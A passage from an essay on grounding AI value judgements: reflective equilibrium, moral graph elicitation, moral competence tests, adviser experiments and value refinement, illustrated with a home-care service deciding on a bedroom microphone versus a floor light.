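Rawls preferred a wide reflective equilibrium, which must also fit relevant arguments and background theories, including scientific ones. These could break the tie. For example, the service's records might show that switching off the sensors is less dangerous than the care worker thought, which would remove the contradiction. The philosopher Norman Daniels added that a background theory must have some independent support. Suppose the service claims that bedrooms deserve special protection, but its only evidence is that care workers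 refuse microphones there. The claim then gives those refusals no further support.

The best-known objection is that a coherent set of views can still be wrong. Richard Brandt argued that nobody has shown why people's initial confidence in their moral beliefs should make those beliefs credible, so the result might be a coherent fiction. Care workers who sincerely believe that people with dementia should have no say could reach a perfect equilibrium in which autonomy has almost no weight. Defenders reply that a wide equilibrium has to withstand every relevant argument, and that a view that has done so is more credible than one nobody has examined. This is fair, but it makes coherence one piece of evidence among others, and someone who rejects every argument on behalf of people with dementia can still reach equilibrium.

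The method also has its own trade-off. A high weight on faithfulness mostly preserves what people already thought, while a low weight can overturn much of it. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method, the topic or the person should determine these weights.

Members of a group are also unlikely to all reach the same equilibrium. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated a community in which each member was certain to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard for the community to converge on a small number of them. A service with many care workers and clients therefore needs some way to make decisions when people still disagree after careful thought.

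### A process that people consider fair

Votes and averages are the obvious ways to do that. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that these ignore the different situations people have in mind, and what people learn as their values develop. Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, asks which values are wiser in which context. They tried it with 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. It works as follows:

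1. Each participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. One of the three on offer came from a Christian girl considering an abortion.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what the participant would pay attention to when answering. It turns the reply into a "values card", which lists the things the participant considers important in themselves.
3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.
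4. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context.
5. PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed for ranking web pages, ranks the values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly.

In this sense, one value is wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that context. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other or balance it against further concerns. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

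PageRank can raise a value that few people proposed. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose towards the top of the ranking as more people took part, although it fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is an encouraging sign that the process can identify relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand, but the evidence covers only one value on one question.

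Participants mostly approved of the process, and 89.1% felt well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought the position was fair. This matters because people accept a decision more easily when the process took their view seriously, even if that view did not prevail.

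But participants could judge only whether a value's position was fair, not whether a model's decisions were right, because nobody had yet trained a model on the graph. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by giving half of the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If a majority approved of both moves, the arrow would reflect how the stories were written.

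It also matters which participants are dissatisfied. If a home-care service consulted 89 care workers and 11 clients, and all the care workers but none of the clients found the result fair, the endorsement rate would still be 89%. A service should report endorsement separately for the people who have to live with the decisions.

Even a perfectly fair graph would not replace the weights. It might show that, for clients at home at night, helping them understand their risks is wiser than simply keeping them safe. N1 and N2 share that context and differ only in how much harm a fall would do. The graph contains no amounts, so it would give no reason why that difference should matter unless someone made "a client on blood thinners" a separate context. About 4% of conflicts between values also stayed unresolved.

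### Getting the answer right for the right reasons

A fair process can still produce a model that gives acceptable answers for bad reasons. Suppose nearly all the bad falls in the service's records happened at night. A flexible model might then learn to call a nurse after any fall at night, however slight. It would do well on similar records but fail a client who falls badly during the day.

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors use "moral performance" to mean the ability to produce morally appropriate answers. Moral competence requires basing those answers on morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the related "facsimile problem", which is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

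Joshua May, a philosopher and one of the co-authors, explained to the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, how tests could distinguish the two. The tests should use new questions, because language models have already seen the standard ones and the commentary on them. They should also vary both relevant and irrelevant features. For example, a competent model should recognize that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, and its judgment should not depend on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

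Language models have failed both kinds of test. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, very small changes to the labels in Moral Machine dilemmas changed which preferences the models appeared to have. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy, Guyot et al., 2025) hid the morally relevant facts of a case among irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than people at finding those facts.

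*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that such criticisms go too far, partly because open-ended questions do not bring out everything a model could say. When frontier models wrote checklists of what a good analysis of a case should cover, they included 83% to 89% of the considerations on human-written checklists, and at least 2.26 times as many distinct relevant considerations as those checklists did. A service could therefore use a language model to look for values that nobody has scored. But a model that can list considerations may not weigh them well or base its own verdicts on them.

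A weighted sum makes it easy to check which considerations produced a verdict, but the scores may not describe what matters. J3 and N2 both have a privacy score of -1, though J3 passes one symptom to a doctor and N2 has a device listening in a bedroom every night. If those are different kinds of loss, the model has no good reason to treat them alike, even if its verdict on N2 is correct.

### Do people care about an adviser's reasons?

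The experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separated agreement about decisions from agreement about reasons. It gave 121 people advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. In one of these, the user had to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who had scored higher on benevolence than on achievement in a values questionnaire, the three advisers said roughly this:

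| Adviser | Advice | Reason | Chosen across all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay home | Friendships last longer if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

The most popular adviser used the person's own values to argue for the opposite decision. The first two advisers recommended the same decision for different reasons, so comparing them is the best test of whether reasons matter. Their results did not differ reliably, so the third adviser's popularity doesn't establish that people care more about reasons than decisions. People may just like hearing a case for the other side in terms they accept.

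The researchers also inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. Someone who values benevolence may still have wanted to stay home, so the adviser that was supposed to disagree with them may have agreed.

A later part of the experiment is more relevant to the client with the microphone. Participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and could also choose none of them. They chose none 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The preference for the adviser that shared only their reasons also disappeared. A service therefore needs the client's permission as well as a good argument, because a client may agree with the assistant about what matters and still not want it to decide.

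### A procedure for new cases

Each of these approaches can catch a fault that the others miss, and a service can combine them in five steps:

1. Look for an option that avoids the conflict.
2. Check whether the judgements settle the case between the best remaining options.
3. Check that the case resembles the judged ones in kind as well as in its scores.
4. If it passes both checks, act and state which judgements the decision relies on.
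5. Otherwise, ask the people concerned, and use a safe default until they answer.

The search for another option comes first because it may make the weights unnecessary. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) illustrates this with an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. If they consider only splitting it or fighting over it, one can gain only what the other loses. Then they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

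London and Mohseni call this process value refinement, and prove a theorem about dilemmas in which option A is better on one value and the alternative is better on another. The decision maker divides A into two more specific versions. If the decision maker thinks there is a real chance that one version is better on both values than every other option, then refinement has a positive probability of revealing such a version, which the decision maker can choose without knowing the weights. London and Mohseni consider this condition mild because it fails only if the decision maker is certain that no such version exists. But the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the theorem does not establish how large the probability is. It gives a service a reason to look for such a version but does not guarantee that the service will find one.

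A companion theorem shows that looking more closely is worthwhile on average if doing so causes no loss. Suppose "monitor the client at night" seems to be worth 4 units, and a closer look reveals two equally likely ways of doing it, worth 6 and 2. Someone who can choose between them gets 6 instead of 4. When looking does cause a loss, and each round is expected to gain less than the one before, one should stop once the expected gain falls below the loss. With expected gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 and a loss of 1 per round, that means two rounds.

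### N1 and N2 again

Suppose the service finds a floor light that comes on when the client steps out of bed. It records nothing, the client doesn't mind it, and it improves safety half as much as the microphone does. Once the microphone is in use, the light adds no further safety. The table shows the difference vectors for each comparison and what the care worker's judgements J1 to J4 imply.

| Comparison | N1 | N2 (blood thinners) |
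|---|---|---|
| Microphone instead of nothing | (2, -1, -1): open | (3, -1, -1): use the microphone |
| Light instead of nothing | (1, 0, 0): use the light | (1.5, 0, 0): use the light |
| Microphone instead of light | (1, -1, -1): use the light | (1.5, -1, -1): open |

Adding the light as an option settles N1, which was open, and reopens N2, which was settled. In N1, the light is now the best option on all compatible weights. Choosing it over the microphone has the same difference vector as letting a client leave the location tracker at home, which J2 and J4 settle. In N2, the earlier result showed only that a microphone is better than doing nothing. The microphone is still better than the light with weights of 3, 2 and 2, but the light is better with the autonomy-leaning weights. A case is therefore settled only for the options that someone has thought of, and a service that skips the first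 step may justify an unnecessary intrusion.

N1 also passes the resemblance check fairly easily. Refusing the microphone is much like the care worker's decision in J4 not to send footage to the family for a slight gain in safety. The service can fit the light and tell the client that there is no microphone because it has let clients take small risks for something they badly wanted, and has protected their privacy when the gain in safety was slight.

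Stating the judgements gives the client something specific to dispute. The client might reply that they are terrified of falling and would welcome the microphone. The microphone's autonomy score then changes from -1 to +1, and its comparison with the light becomes (1, 1, -1). This is J3 plus a unit of autonomy, so the judgements now favour the microphone. A service that reported only a probability would be less likely to learn that one of its scores was wrong.

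In N2, the client and a care worker should choose between the microphone and the light. The service can install the light tonight, since it is better than nothing on any positive weights. Even if no light were available, the service should ask the client before relying on J1 and J3, because nightly listening differs in kind from a single call or a single disclosure. If the service cannot ask the client in time, the argument from J1 and J3 supports using the microphone until someone can review the decision. The service should record the client's answer and the reason for it, so that it can use them in the next similar case.

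### Can judgements ever show what one ought to do?

A familiar objection, usually traced to David Hume, is that facts about what is the case never by themselves imply what ought to be the case. A care worker's judgment that it was right to call a nurse is a fact about the care worker. The weights, the results on held-out dilemmas and the share of participants who found their value's position fair (89%) are also facts about what is the case. It seems that no number of such facts can show that a service ought to listen to anyone's bedroom.

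The objection is correct about prediction, but the argument from J1 and J3 can start from the judgements themselves rather than from the fact that the care worker made them. When the service addresses the care worker, its premise is that calling the nurse is right. This is already a claim about what one ought to do, and the care worker accepts it. The records help the service find premises that its listener shares. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly describe moral learning as a series of steps from one value to a wiser one, where each step has its own justification and does not depend on a universal rule.

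This kind of justification is always addressed to someone. Rawls called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths, though other philosophers think it can provide evidence of such truths. On either view, an argument that relies on J3 gives no reason to a person who rejects J3. The service then has to find other premises that the person accepts, or admit that it has none.

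Whether a justification is adequate depends on who it is addressed to. A manager who cares only about costs could be given a good argument, from premises the manager accepts, for ignoring every client's objections. That would justify the decision to the manager, but the service owes a justification to the clients, because they have to live with the decision. Its argument has to start from premises they can accept. For a client who no longer understands the question, the premises have to come from the client's earlier wishes and the views of someone who can speak for them.

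People can accept the same decision without accepting the same premises. In his later work, Rawls hoped that citizens with different moral outlooks could support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. Similarly, in N1, a daughter worried about falls and a client who hates being watched can both prefer the floor light to the microphone, although the daughter may do so only because the client would unplug the microphone.
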